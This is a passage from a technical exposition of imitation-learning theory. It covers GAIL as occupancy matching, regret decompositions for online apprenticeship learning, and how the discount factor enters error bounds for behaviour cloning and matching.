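The first stage chooses $\tilde r$, the $r$ that maximises $\min_\mu L(\mu,r)$. The second chooses $\tilde\mu$, the $\mu$ that minimises $L(\mu,\tilde r)$, because the terms without $\mu$ don't affect the choice. Since $L$ is strictly convex in $\mu$ and concave in $r$, and the polytope is closed and bounded, a minimax theorem lets us swap the minimum and maximum. Let $\mu_A$ be the solution of $\min_\mu\max_r L(\mu,r)$. Then $\mu_A$ and $\tilde r$ form a saddle point, so $\mu_A$ also minimises $L(\mu,\tilde r)$. A strictly convex function has only one minimiser, so $\mu_A=\tilde\mu$.

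In the swapped problem we can do the maximisation over $r$ first. It gives the convex conjugate of the regulariser, $\psi^*(x)=\max_r\,[\langle x,r\rangle-\psi(r)]$, at the point $x=\mu_E-\mu$. Hence

$$\tilde\mu=\arg\min_\mu\;\big[\psi^*(\mu_E-\mu)-H(\mu)\big].$$

Inferring a reward and then optimising it is therefore the same as matching occupancies, and the regulariser $\psi$ determines how the method measures the mismatch. If $\psi$ is constant, the conjugate is infinite unless $\mu=\mu_E$, so the match must be exact. If $\psi$ is zero on a class $\mathcal R$ and infinite outside it, the conjugate is the distance $d_{\mathcal R}$. The two apprenticeship methods are of this type, with an added entropy term. Weight vectors of length at most 1 give Abbeel and Ng's distance between feature expectations. Nonnegative weights that sum to 1 give Syed and Schapire's objective, which is the largest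 shortfall on any single feature.

Ho and Ermon wanted a regulariser that allows almost any reward and still tolerates small mismatches. They chose one that requires positive rewards and takes an average over the expert's data:

$$\psi_{\mathrm{GA}}(r)=\sum_{s,a}\mu_E(s,a)\Big[r(s,a)-\ln\!\big(1-e^{-r(s,a)}\big)\Big].$$

The penalty becomes very large if a pair that the expert visits gets a reward close to zero. In the conjugate, the terms $\mu_E r$ cancel, which leaves $-\mu_\pi r+\mu_E\ln(1-e^{-r})$ to maximise at each pair. Substituting $D=e^{-r}$, a number between 0 and 1, gives

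$$\psi_{\mathrm{GA}}^*(\mu_E-\mu_\pi)=\max_{D}\sum_{s,a}\Big[\mu_\pi(s,a)\ln D(s,a)+\mu_E(s,a)\ln\!\big(1-D(s,a)\big)\Big].$$

This is the objective of a classifier that has to tell the learner's pairs from the expert's, with $D(s,a)$ the estimated probability that a pair came from the learner. The best classifier is $D=\mu_\pi/(\mu_\pi+\mu_E)$. Putting it back into the sum gives $D_{\mathrm{JS}}-2\ln 2$, where

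$$D_{\mathrm{JS}}=\mathrm{KL}\!\left(\mu_\pi\,\Big\|\,\tfrac{\mu_\pi+\mu_E}{2}\right)+\mathrm{KL}\!\left(\mu_E\,\Big\|\,\tfrac{\mu_\pi+\mu_E}{2}\right)$$

is the Jensen–Shannon divergence in Ho and Ermon's scaling and $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum p\ln(p/q)$. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is at most $\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{JS}}}$, so a small divergence still guarantees a small value gap.

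In the two-state example, the expert always goes from A to B, and the learner goes with probability one half. The expert never stays in A, so the classifier outputs $D=1$ for staying, and the reward $-\ln D$ is zero. For going to B, and for every step in B, $D\approx0.476$ and the reward is about 0.74. The learner maximizes this reward by going at once, as the expert does. When the two occupancy measures are equal, $D$ is one half on every state-action pair that the expert and learner visit, so the classifier can do no better than chance.

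### The training loop and its variants

GAIL represents both the policy and the discriminator $D$ as neural networks and repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy and record the state-action pairs it visits.
2. Take a gradient step on the discriminator that raises the average of $\ln D$ on the learner's pairs plus the average of $\ln(1-D)$ on the expert's.
3. Take a step on the policy that raises its return under the reward $-\ln D$, plus an optional entropy bonus.

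For the policy step, Ho and Ermon use trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which limits the KL divergence between the old and new policies. Without this limit, a noisy gradient estimate could ruin the policy in one step. The entropy term makes the solution unique in the derivation, but Ho and Ermon set its weight to zero in their experiments on every task except one.

The loop uses few demonstrations but much interaction with the environment. To train a simulated humanoid, GAIL used 1,500 policy updates with 50,000 state-action pairs each, or 75 million pairs. The smallest demonstration set for that task had 80 trajectories of about 50 pairs each. Ho and Ermon report that GAIL needed about as much interaction as TRPO had needed to train the experts from the true reward.

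Changing the classifier's loss changes the divergence. Let the discriminator assign each pair a score $z(s,a)$, higher for pairs that look like the learner's, and choose the scores to minimise

$$\sum_{s,a}\big[\mu_\pi(s,a)\,\ell(z(s,a))+\mu_E(s,a)\,\ell(-z(s,a))\big].$$

Ho and Ermon prove that any strictly decreasing convex loss $\ell$ corresponds to a regulariser, with $\ell(z)$ as the policy's reward. Training then minimises an f-divergence, which compares two distributions using the ratio of their probabilities at each point. The logistic loss $\ln(1+e^{-z})$ gives GAIL. With the exponential loss $e^{-z}$, the smallest possible loss at a state-action pair is $2\sqrt{\mu_\pi\mu_E}$, so training minimises the squared Hellinger distance, $\sum(\sqrt{\mu_E}-\sqrt{\mu_\pi})^2$. The training loop has the same three steps whichever loss is used.

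All f-divergences saturate when the occupancy measures barely overlap. If the learner is on a street parallel to the expert's, a good classifier soon recognises every state-action pair as the learner's. $D$ is then close to 1 and the reward close to 0 along the whole route, whether the expert's street is one block away or ten. Zhu and colleagues describe this as losing the learning signal when the learner most needs it.

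The Wasserstein variant replaces the classifier with a critic $g$, which must be 1-Lipschitz. The critic's step raises the average of $g$ on the expert's pairs minus its average on the learner's, and the policy's step uses $g$ as the reward. Since $g$ can change only gradually with distance, it can increase towards the expert's street, so that the learner earns more reward as it gets closer. In practice, implementations usually penalize the critic's gradient, which enforces the Lipschitz condition only approximately.

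### Splitting the value gap between two players

GAIL's derivation identifies the policy at the solution of the game, but it doesn't prove that alternating small steps reach that solution or establish how much data they need. In *Online Apprenticeship Learning*, Shani, Zahavy and Mannor (2021) answered both questions for problems with finitely many states by treating each player as an online learner.

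An online learner makes a decision in each round without knowing what will happen in later rounds. Its regret is its total loss minus that of the best fixed decision in hindsight, or of a specified comparator. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the learner's average loss per round approaches the comparator's.

In round $k$ of the imitation game, let $r_k$ be the reward player's choice and $\mu_k$ the occupancy measure of the policy $\pi_k$. Write $r^*$ for the true reward and $\hat\mu_E$ for the estimate of the expert's occupancy measure from the demonstrations. Adding and subtracting terms gives, in the infinite-horizon form that Viano and colleagues use,

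$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=1}^K\big[J(\pi_E)-J(\pi_k)\big]=\underbrace{\sum_{k=1}^K\langle\mu_E-\mu_k,\,r_k\rangle}_{\text{policy player}}+\underbrace{\sum_{k=1}^K\langle\hat\mu_E-\mu_k,\,r^*-r_k\rangle}_{\text{reward player}}+\underbrace{\sum_{k=1}^K\langle\mu_E-\hat\mu_E,\,r^*-r_k\rangle}_{\text{estimation error}}.$$

The policy player's term is its regret against the expert, which is how much more the expert would have earned under the rewards that the game produced. The reward player's term is its regret against the true reward, which neither player has access to. The estimation error is at most $2K\max_{r\in\mathcal R}|\langle\mu_E-\hat\mu_E,r\rangle|$.

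If both regrets are at most a constant times $\sqrt K$, their contribution to the average value gap over $K$ rounds shrinks like $1/\sqrt K$, so four times as many rounds halve it. The estimation error per round doesn't shrink with $K$, because only more demonstrations can improve $\hat\mu_E$.

The identity holds for any sequences of policies and rewards, and it requires neither an entropy term nor a minimax theorem. The policy player only has to do about as well as the expert and never has to find the best policy for a reward. Shani and colleagues use the theory of repeated games to prove a similar inequality with a stronger comparator, the worst reward in the class.

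### The easy player and the hard player

The reward player's payoff is linear in its own decision. For rewards $w\cdot\phi(s,a)$ with $\|w\|_2\le1$, the gradient in round $k$ is $g_k=\hat\phi_E-\bar\phi_{\pi_k}$, the estimated difference in feature expectations. The player starts at $w_1=0$ and updates

$$w_{k+1}=\Pi\big(w_k+\eta\,g_k\big),$$

where $\Pi$ shrinks any vector longer than 1 back to length 1. The reward rises for features that the expert shows more often than the learner, and falls for the others.

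Projecting onto the unit ball never increases the distance to a point inside it, including the true weights $w^*$. Therefore

$$\|w_{k+1}-w^*\|^2\le\|w_k-w^*\|^2-2\eta\,g_k\cdot(w^*-w_k)+\eta^2\|g_k\|^2.$$

Rearranging and summing over the rounds cancels all the squared distances except the first and the last. If feature vectors have length at most 1, then $\|g_k\|\le2$ and the regret is at most $1/(2\eta)+2\eta K$. With step size $\eta=1/(2\sqrt K)$, this bound equals $2\sqrt K$. After 10,000 rounds, the reward player therefore contributes at most 0.02 per unit of effective horizon to the average value gap, regardless of the number of states. Estimating $\bar\phi_{\pi_k}$ from sampled trajectories adds some error.

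The policy player could use an equally simple method if it knew the transition law. Its payoff is linear in the occupancy measure, so it could take gradient steps on that measure and project back onto the polytope defined by the flow equations. Viano and colleagues point out that it can't compute this projection without the transition law.

The player can instead adjust the action probabilities state by state, multiplying the probability of action $a$ by $\exp(\eta\,Q_k(s,a))$ and rescaling, where $Q_k$ is the action-value function of $\pi_k$ under $r_k$. To compete with the expert, the player needs accurate values in the states the expert visits. But its data come from its own policies, which may seldom reach those states, so its value estimates there may be inaccurate. Early proofs assume this problem doesn't arise, while later ones analyze algorithms that add an exploration bonus to the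 values of poorly known actions.

### From an average to a policy

The decomposition bounds the average value gap of $K$ policies, and the user wants one. Online-to-batch conversion draws an index $\hat k$ uniformly from $1,\dots,K$ and returns $\pi_{\hat k}$. Since each policy is equally likely,

$$\mathbb E\big[J(\pi_E)-J(\pi_{\hat k})\big]=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K\big[J(\pi_E)-J(\pi_k)\big],$$

so the expected value gap of the drawn policy equals the average.

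The last policy has no such guarantee. Suppose the learner takes the river road in odd rounds and the hill road in even rounds, because the reward player always rewards the road not taken in the previous round. If the expert divides its trips equally between the roads, the learner's average occupancy measure matches the expert's, but none of its individual policies does. If only the river road earns true reward, half of the policies outperform the expert and the other half earn nothing.

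A policy drawn at random from MWAL's mixture can still be bad. MWAL draws a new policy before each trajectory, so each trajectory's expected return equals the average over all the policies. Syed and Schapire note that at least one policy in the mixture must satisfy the guarantee on its own, but the learner can't identify it without the true reward.

### Online apprenticeship learning

Online apprenticeship learning (OAL), the algorithm of Shani and colleagues, makes one small update to each player, the policy and the reward, after every episode, without ever solving a full reinforcement-learning problem. It estimates the transition law from counts of observed transitions and computes the current policy's action values with an exploration bonus that shrinks as one over the square root of the number of visits. It then updates the policy with the exponential rule and the reward with a gradient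 step, clipping every reward entry to $[0,1]$.

For a finite-horizon problem with $S$ states, $A$ actions, $K$ episodes and $N_E$ expert trajectories, Shani and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the accumulated value gap under the worst reward with values in $[0,1]$ is at most

$$\tilde O\!\left(\sqrt{H^4S^2AK}+\sqrt{\frac{H^3SA\,K^2}{N_E}}\right).$$

Dividing by $K$ and solving for the number of episodes gives an interaction complexity of about $H^4S^2A/\varepsilon^2$. The total error also includes a term that depends only on the demonstrations. The dependence on $K$ is the same as in ordinary reinforcement learning with a known reward, so having to do well under every reward at once doesn't slow the rate. The bound is of little use for predicting how many episodes are needed in practice. With 1,000 states, four actions, $H=100$ and $\varepsilon=10$, it gives 4 trillion episodes,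 before constants and logarithms.

The result also bears on whether an imitator should explore when it already has expert demonstrations. Shani and colleagues ran OAL with and without the bonus in a small tabular problem, averaging over 400 random seeds for each number of demonstrations. The bonus consistently lowered the regret, even when the learner started with a transition model estimated from the expert's trajectories. They argue that with enough demonstrations the learner could infer the transition law in the states that matter, but that a small number leaves some transitions uncertain even along the expert's trajectories.

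They also tested neural-network versions of OAL, which the regret bound doesn't cover, on simulated robots with ten expert trajectories per task. With either linear or neural-network rewards, OAL outperformed GAIL, although GAIL's poor result on the humanoid partly reflects a smaller budget than Ho and Ermon had used. The linear rewards did almost as well as the neural ones. This weakens Ho and Ermon's objection that linear classes are too narrow, since a reward that fits the true one badly can still lead to a good policy.

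### Reusing data from recent policies

OAL's reward player can estimate the learner's occupancy measure from a transition model. Methods without such a model, like GAIL, estimate it from fresh trajectories of the current policy, so every reward step requires new interaction with the environment. Practitioners have long reduced this interaction by reusing old trajectories, but these come from earlier policies and so bias the reward player's gradient. Chen, Giammarino and colleagues proved in *Provably Efficient Off-Policy Adversarial Imitation Learning with Convergence Guarantees* (2024) that this bias can be harmless even without correction.

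Their reward player compares the expert with the average of the $N$ most recent policies. Because the exponential rule with a small step size changes the action probabilities in any state by only about $A/\sqrt K$ per round, those policies have similar occupancy measures. In a finite-horizon tabular problem with unlimited demonstrations and $B$ new trajectories per round, the accumulated value gap is at most

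$$\tilde O\!\left(\sqrt{H^4S^2AK}+\sqrt{H^2SAK}+H^2A(N-1)\sqrt K+\sqrt{\frac{H^3SAK}{BN}}\right).$$

The third term is the error added by using old data, and the last is the sampling error that old data reduce. The average gap still goes to zero if $N$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt K$. Balancing the last two terms gives a best $N$ of about $(S/(HAB))^{1/3}$, so reuse helps most when there are many states.

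The theorem is better evidence that reuse is safe than that it helps. The sampling error is always smaller than the policy player's term, $\sqrt{H^4S^2AK}$, so reducing the sampling error hardly changes the total. Chen and colleagues' experiments show a much larger benefit. In empty grid rooms with sides of 3, 5 and 9 cells, a learner that reused data from 32 policies matched the expert after about 1,000 interactions. With only fresh data, the learner needed 10,000 in the smallest room and more in the others. Without its hidden constants, the formula for the best $N$ gives less than 1 in all three rooms, which would mean no reuse. It does correctly predict that larger rooms favour a larger $N$, since learning with data from only four policies became slower as the rooms grew.

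Chen and colleagues tested the method with neural networks on three simulated walking and running tasks. Every amount of data reuse they tried beat fresh data alone, but the best amount varied across tasks without a clear pattern. They also report that the method still works in practice when the reward player reuses data from all earlier policies, which their theorem doesn't cover.

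## Why does the discount factor enter the error bounds?

Nearly every guarantee for an imitation learner contains a power of the effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$. The textbook bound for behaviour cloning contains its square, while the bound for occupancy matching contains only the first power. With $\gamma=0.99$, the learner can make a mistake at any of roughly 100 steps that matter, and each mistake can reduce the rewards at roughly 100 later steps. A bound based on errors in single actions has to account for both effects.

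### The performance-difference lemma

The performance-difference lemma builds the value gap from $Q^\pi(s,a)-V^\pi(s)$, the gain from deviating once from the learner's policy $\pi$. The gap is the average of these gains over the expert's occupancy measure, times the effective horizon:

$$J(\pi_E)-J(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\mu_E(s,a)\,\big[Q^\pi(s,a)-V^\pi(s)\big].$$

Zhang and Ross (2021), in *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion*, credit the lemma to Kakade and Langford (2002). It follows from the flow equation. Multiply the expert's flow equation by $V^\pi(s)$ and sum over the states:

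$$\sum_s\nu_E(s)V^\pi(s)=(1-\gamma)J(\pi)+\gamma\sum_{s,a}\mu_E(s,a)\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)V^\pi(s').$$

Solving this equation for $(1-\gamma)J(\pi)$ and subtracting the result from $(1-\gamma)J(\pi_E)=\sum\mu_E(s,a)\,r(s,a)$ gives a sum over state-action pairs. Each pair contributes $r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)V^\pi(s')-V^\pi(s)$, weighted by $\mu_E(s,a)$. By the Bellman equation, the first two terms sum to $Q^\pi(s,a)$.

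### The squared bound and the linear bound

Let $p$ be the average action error on the expert's states,

$$p=\sum_s\nu_E(s)\,\mathrm{TV}\big(\pi_E(\cdot\mid s),\,\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big).$$

If the expert is deterministic, $p$ is the probability that the learner chooses a different action in a state drawn from the expert's state occupancy. Since $V^\pi(s)$ is the average of $Q^\pi(s,a)$ over the learner's own actions, the lemma's average over the expert's actions in state $s$ equals

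$$\sum_a\big[\pi_E(a\mid s)-\pi(a\mid s)\big]\,Q^\pi(s,a).$$

Action values lie between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$, so this sum is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the total variation distance between the two action distributions. The lemma supplies the other factor. This gives the squared bound for cloning, shown here beside the linear bound for matching:

$$\text{cloning: } J(\pi_E)-J(\pi)\le\frac{p}{(1-\gamma)^2},\qquad \text{matching: } J(\pi_E)-J(\pi)\le\frac{\mathrm{TV}(\mu_E,\mu_\pi)}{1-\gamma}.$$

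A second proof of the squared bound shows how the two are related. Write $P_\pi\nu$ for the distribution one step after $\nu$ under policy $\pi$. Subtracting the expert's flow equation from the learner's gives

$$\nu_\pi-\nu_E=\gamma P_\pi(\nu_\pi-\nu_E)+\gamma(P_\pi-P_{\pi_E})\nu_E.$$

The first term on the right passes on the difference that already exists, and the second adds the effect of new action errors. Taking total variation distances gives $\mathrm{TV}(\nu_\pi,\nu_E)\le\gamma\,\mathrm{TV}(\nu_\pi,\nu_E)+\gamma p$, so the state occupancies differ by at most $\gamma p/(1-\gamma)$. The actions themselves add at most $p$, hence

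$$\mathrm{TV}(\mu_\pi,\mu_E)\le p+\frac{\gamma p}{1-\gamma}=\frac{p}{1-\gamma}.$$

In the error bounds, action errors are multiplied by the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), once when they change the occupancy measure and again when that change affects the return.

Xu, Li and Yu (2019), in *On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning*, take this second approach, using matrix inverses. They allow rewards from $-R_{\max}$ to $R_{\max}$, so both bounds have a factor of $2R_{\max}$. If rewards lie in $[0,1]$, subtracting one half from each leaves the value gap unchanged and makes $R_{\max}=1/2$, so the factor becomes 1. For GAIL, they assume a perfect discriminator and bound the value gap by $\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{JS}}}/(1-\gamma)$, using Ho and Ermon's scaling of the divergence.

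Xu, Li and Yu (2020), in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, prove the same linear dependence for other f-divergences, including the KL divergence in both directions and the squared Hellinger distance. Their theorem for behaviour cloning shows that if the average KL divergence from the expert's action distribution to the learner's, which behaviour cloning minimises, is at most $\kappa$, the value gap is at most $\sqrt{2\kappa}/(1-\gamma)^2$. A sharper form of Pinsker's inequality, which the 2019 paper uses, would halve this bound. They add that the comparison doesn't show that GAIL is better overall. The bounds start from different errors, and a given occupancy distance may be much harder to achieve than an action error of the same size.

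### A slip with lasting consequences

Suppose a car is on a good road, state G. "Stay" earns 1 and keeps it there. "Slip" earns 0 and puts it in a ditch for ever, where it earns nothing. The expert always stays, and the learner slips with probability $p$ at each step. The learner's value in G satisfies $V=(1-p)(1+\gamma V)$, so $V=(1-p)/(1-\gamma+\gamma p)$. Subtracting this from the expert's value of $1/(1-\gamma)$ gives

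$$J(\pi_E)-J(\pi)=\frac{p}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma+\gamma p)}.$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, the expert's return is 100 and the numbers are:

| Slip probability $p$ | Occupancy distance | Value gap | Squared bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 0.091 | 9.1 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 0.503 | 50.3 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 0.917 | 91.7 | 1,000 |

If $\gamma=0.99$ and a learner earns no reward after its first slip, a learner that copies the expert correctly 99% of the time loses half the return. The performance-difference lemma accounts for the whole loss. It also applies at a lower slip probability, such as $p=0.001$. Slipping is then worth nothing, while staying is worth $1/(1-\gamma+\gamma p)$, or about 91. Multiplying 91 by the slip probability and by the effective horizon of $1/(1-\gamma)=100$ gives a loss of about 9.

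The squared bound is nearly exact when $p$ is much smaller than $1-\gamma$. For larger $p$, it overstates the loss and soon exceeds the largest possible return, because it counts new slips as further losses even after the car is in the ditch.

The linear bound is exact for every $p$ because this reward is the worst case for the learner. The expert's occupancy measure puts all its weight on staying in G, and the learner's puts weight $(1-\gamma)(1-p)/(1-\gamma+\gamma p)$ there. The total variation distance is the difference between these weights, $p/(1-\gamma+\gamma p)$, and dividing it by $1-\gamma$ gives the value gap.

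If the car returned to the road one step after a slip, the learner would earn $1-p$ per step on average. The value gap would be $p/(1-\gamma)$, or 1 instead of 50.3 for $p=0.01$. The second factor of the effective horizon appears only when a mistake has lasting consequences.

Xu and colleagues support their squared bound with an example in which only the first action matters. It leads permanently to a good state with reward 1 or a bad state with reward $-1$. The expert chooses the good state with probability 0.9 and the learner with probability 0.85, so the gap is $0.1\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. The average action error $p$ is $0.05(1-\gamma)$, because the first step has $1-\gamma$ of the discounted weight. The bound in terms of $p$ is then $0.1/(1-\gamma)$, which is almost exact. The example does not show that their KL theorem is tight, although Xu and colleagues present it as evidence of that.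 The average KL divergence is about $0.011(1-\gamma)$, and its square root makes the theorem's bound grow like $(1-\gamma)^{-3/2}$, faster than the gap.

### Where the second factor goes

Occupancy matching doesn't reduce the loss from a slip. With $p=0.001$, the occupancy distance is already 0.091, and the linear bound gives the same loss of 9.1. To bring the distance down to 0.01, the learner has to reduce its slip probability to about 0.0001. The factor of 100 missing from the linear bound is now part of the training problem, because the slip probability must be about 100 times smaller than the target distance.

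A behaviour cloner has trouble solving that problem because the recordings show only the good road. Once its policy fits them, they contain little information about how often it will slip. A learner that can run its own policy finds out quickly. With $p=0.001$, about 9% of the pairs it samples from its own occupancy measure are in the ditch, where the expert never goes, so a discriminator can easily recognise them. The slip is easy to detect because its consequences last so long, which is also why it does so much harm. But the learner has to act in the environment to see those consequences, and Xu and colleagues note that GAIL needs this interaction to achieve its linear bound. In their tests on simulated robots, the adversarial methods generally needed more than 2 million steps to perform reasonably.

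The policy player's regret shows how the cost depends on $\gamma$, even if we assume that the learner knows the transition law and can compute all action values exactly. After $K$ rounds, the exponential update with a suitable step size has a regret of at most $B\sqrt{K\ln A/2}$ in each state, where $A$ is the number of actions and $B$ is the range of the values. Here $B=1/(1-\gamma)$, and the performance-difference lemma contributes another $1/(1-\gamma)$. The average value gap under the rewards in the game is therefore at most

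$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{\ln A}{2K}},\qquad\text{so}\qquad K=\frac{\ln A}{2(1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2}$$

rounds are enough for accuracy $\varepsilon$. With four actions, $\gamma=0.99$ and $\varepsilon=10$, that is about 690,000 policy updates. The effective horizon enters to the fourth power, but here it multiplies the learner's own work, while the expert need not record anything more.

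### From error bounds to numbers of demonstrations

Estimates from $n$ independent samples usually have an error of order $1/\sqrt n$. If the average action error is $c/\sqrt n$ for some constant $c$, the squared bound guarantees a value gap of at most $\varepsilon$ once

$$n\ge\frac{c^2}{(1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2}.$$

If the errors in the cloned policy and the estimated occupancy are both $c/\sqrt{n}$, matching needs only $c^2/((1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2)$ samples to bring its bound down to $\varepsilon$. The bound for behavioral cloning is larger by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, and solving for $n$ squares that factor. With $\gamma=0.99$, cloning therefore needs 10,000 times as many samples by these bounds.

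The 2019 paper lists these two rates for behaviour cloning and GAIL. Its cloning entry also contains the term $S\ln A$, where $S$ is the number of states, because there are $A^S$ deterministic policies to choose from. Its GAIL entry has no term for the size of the reward class and doesn't follow from the theorem beside it. That theorem contains the square root of an error of order $1/\sqrt n$, so solving it for $n$ would give $(1-\gamma)^{-4}\varepsilon^{-4}$, whose dependence on the horizon is no better and whose dependence on $\varepsilon$ is worse.

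The 2020 paper repairs this. It bounds the value gap by

$$\frac{\|r\|_{\mathcal D}}{1-\gamma}\,\big(\text{approximation error}+\text{estimation error}+\text{optimisation error}\big).$$

The approximation error is the smallest distance to the expert's data that any policy in the learner's class can achieve, and the optimisation error is how far the trained policy's distance exceeds that minimum. The estimation error depends on how well the class $\mathcal D$ of discriminators can fit random noise, and typically shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. The coefficient $\|r\|_{\mathcal D}$ measures how large the weights must be to write the true reward as a weighted sum of discriminators. A small class of discriminators reduces the estimation error but may represent the reward badly. If $\mathcal D$ contains only constant functions, for example, every policy appears to match the expert perfectly.

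When the reward is linear in known features, and the feature vectors and reward weights have length at most 1, the expected distance between the average of $n$ independent feature vectors and the expert's feature expectations is at most $1/\sqrt n$. The estimation term of the imitation game then adds at most $2/((1-\gamma)\sqrt n)$ to the value gap, so $n=4/((1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2)$ samples keep it below $\varepsilon$. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\varepsilon=10$, matching needs 400 state-action pairs, while the textbook cloning bound requires about 150 million for the same accuracy with a million candidate policies. The effective horizon accounts for a factor of 10,000 in this difference, and the constants and the number of policies account for the remaining factor of about 38.

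Cloning doesn't always have an error of order $1/\sqrt n$, however. Suppose the expert is deterministic and belongs to the policy class $\Pi$. A policy whose error exceeds $p$ agrees with all $n$ independent recordings with probability at most $(1-p)^n\le e^{-pn}$. The probability that any such policy in $\Pi$ survives is at most $|\Pi|e^{-pn}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ gives $p=\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$, so

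$$n=\frac{\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{(1-\gamma)^2\,\varepsilon}$$

pairs are enough, as Xu and colleagues prove. For a million policies and $\delta=0.05$, this is about 17,000 pairs. The dependence on the horizon is now the same as for matching, and the dependence on $\varepsilon$ is better. The fourth power is therefore not a general property of cloning, and newer analyses such as that of Foster and colleagues remove the horizon penalty altogether in some settings.

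### Truncation, restarts and the range of action values

The effective horizon also determines how long a demonstration has to be. The steps from $T$ onwards carry a fraction $\gamma^T$ of the total discounted weight. Since $\gamma^T\le e^{-(1-\gamma)T}$, leaving out at most a fraction $\eta$ takes no more than

$$T=\frac{\ln(1/\eta)}{1-\gamma}$$

steps, rounded up. For $\gamma=0.99$, that is 231 steps if the learner can tolerate a loss of 10% of the largest possible return, and 461 if it can tolerate 1%. The required accuracy enters only through a logarithm, so the length of a trajectory depends mainly on $\gamma$. In their 2019 experiments, Xu and colleagues cut every episode after 1,000 steps. This omits a negligible 0.004% of the weight at $\gamma=0.99$, but 37% at $\gamma=0.999$, the value they used to compare how much data each method needs.

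Restarting from $\nu_0$ with probability $1-\gamma$ after each step avoids truncation error. Dai and Gluzman (2021) prove in *Refined Policy Improvement Bounds for MDPs* that the long-run share of visits to each state is then exactly its state occupancy. However, each independent sample takes $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps on average.

Moulin, Neu and Viano (2025), in *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, build such restarts into how their learner interacts with the environment. They argue that the learner needs them unless one makes strong assumptions about the transitions. In the slip example, a learner without restarts would learn nothing more about the road after its first slip.

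Estimating action values adds another factor of the effective horizon. Action values can be as large as $1/(1-\gamma)$, so a given error in the estimated transition probabilities can cause a value error proportional to the effective horizon. An exploration bonus must be at least as large as the possible error, or the learner may wrongly dismiss a good action. The bonuses in Moulin and colleagues' algorithm therefore grow with the range of the estimated values. Their guarantee requires a number of expert samples that grows as $(1-\gamma)^{-2}$, but a number of episodes that grows as $(1-\gamma)^{-9/2}$, each lasting $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps on average.

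### What happens as the discount factor approaches 1

As $\gamma$ tends to 1, the largest possible return grows without limit, so it makes sense to multiply the value gap by $1-\gamma$. Under mild conditions, the rescaled return tends to the long-run average reward per step. After rescaling, the matching bound is $\mathrm{TV}(\mu_E,\mu_\pi)$, which never exceeds 1, but the cloning bound is $p/(1-\gamma)$, which still grows without limit.

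In the slip example, this failure reflects a real loss. The rescaled gap is $p/(1-\gamma+\gamma p)$, which tends to 1 as $\gamma$ tends to 1, for every positive $p$. However rarely the learner slips, it eventually ends up in the ditch, so its long-run average reward is zero. But if $p$ tends to zero with $\gamma$ fixed, the gap tends to zero. The same problem with the order of limits arises in ordinary reinforcement learning. *Performance Bounds for Policy-Based Average Reward Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) examines the classical discounted bound for methods that alternate between estimating a policy's values and improving the policy. If $\gamma$ tends to 1 before the estimation errors tend to zero, the bound can't reproduce the methods' known convergence when there are no errors.

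Zhang and Ross prove that the discounted bounds behind TRPO, the policy update in GAIL, become meaningless as the discount factor approaches 1. Their own bound uses Kemeny's constant $\kappa$, the expected number of steps to reach a state drawn from the policy's long-run distribution. For an ergodic process, this number is the same from every starting state. They show that an average action error of $p$ changes the long-run state distribution by at most $(\kappa-1)p$ in total variation, where $\kappa$ is now the largest value over all policies. Adding the action error $p$ bounds a cloned policy's loss in average reward by $\kappa p$.

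Kemeny's constant thus replaces the effective horizon, but it isn't necessarily smaller. It is at least $(S+1)/2$ in an MDP with $S$ states, so it exceeds 500 in a town with 1,000 crossings. At $\gamma=0.99$, the discounted bound of $100p$ on the rescaled gap is tighter. The slip example violates the ergodicity assumption, since no policy can get the car out of the ditch.

Dai and Gluzman connect the discounted and average-reward bounds. When they bound the difference in state occupancies using the action errors, they replace $1/(1-\gamma)$ with a coefficient that measures how long a change in the state distribution persists under the learner's policy. This coefficient is at most $(S-1)/(1-\gamma|\lambda|)$, where $\lambda$ is the second-largest eigenvalue of the transition matrix in absolute value. If $|\lambda|<1$, the effect of earlier states fades over time and the bound stays finite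 as $\gamma$ tends to 1. In the slip example, the coefficient is $1/(1-\gamma+\gamma p)$, and the resulting bound equals the distance between the two state occupancies.

Some imitation results do not use a discount factor. Wu, Ke and Wu (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with the Average Reward Criterion*, infer a reward and a policy from an expert without knowing which discount factor the expert used, and state a complexity of order $1/\varepsilon^2$. *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (2019) treats the discounted problem but describes the extension to average rewards as easy.

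Removing the discount factor usually requires an assumption about mixing. The mixing time is the number of steps a process needs to come close to its long-run distribution from any starting state. According to *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026), the number of samples needed for average-reward learning is proportional to the mixing time divided by $\varepsilon^2$, and no algorithm can avoid the linear dependence on the mixing time. Roughly speaking, this is because observations less than one mixing time apart are not independent. The sample bounds in *Sharp Convergence and Sample Complexity of Policy Mirror Descent for Average-Reward MDPs* (2026) require one mixing time that holds for every policy, which excludes problems where a policy's long-run behavior depends on its starting state. Moulin and colleagues tried to extend their algorithm to the undiscounted problem but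 did not succeed. They report that existing methods for it either have suboptimal regret or rely on computations that nobody knows how to do efficiently.

### Training with a smaller discount factor

A learner can train with a different discount factor from the one used to evaluate it. *Offline Imitation Learning by Controlling the Effective Planning Horizon* (Ahn, Shim and Lee, 2024) studies learners that cannot interact with the environment. They have a few expert trajectories and a larger set of trajectories from worse behaviour, and they can estimate the transition law from the larger set. Errors in this estimate compound over time much as action errors do, so planning less far ahead can help.

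For an evaluation discount $\gamma$ and a smaller training discount $\hat\gamma$, Ahn and colleagues bound the value gap by

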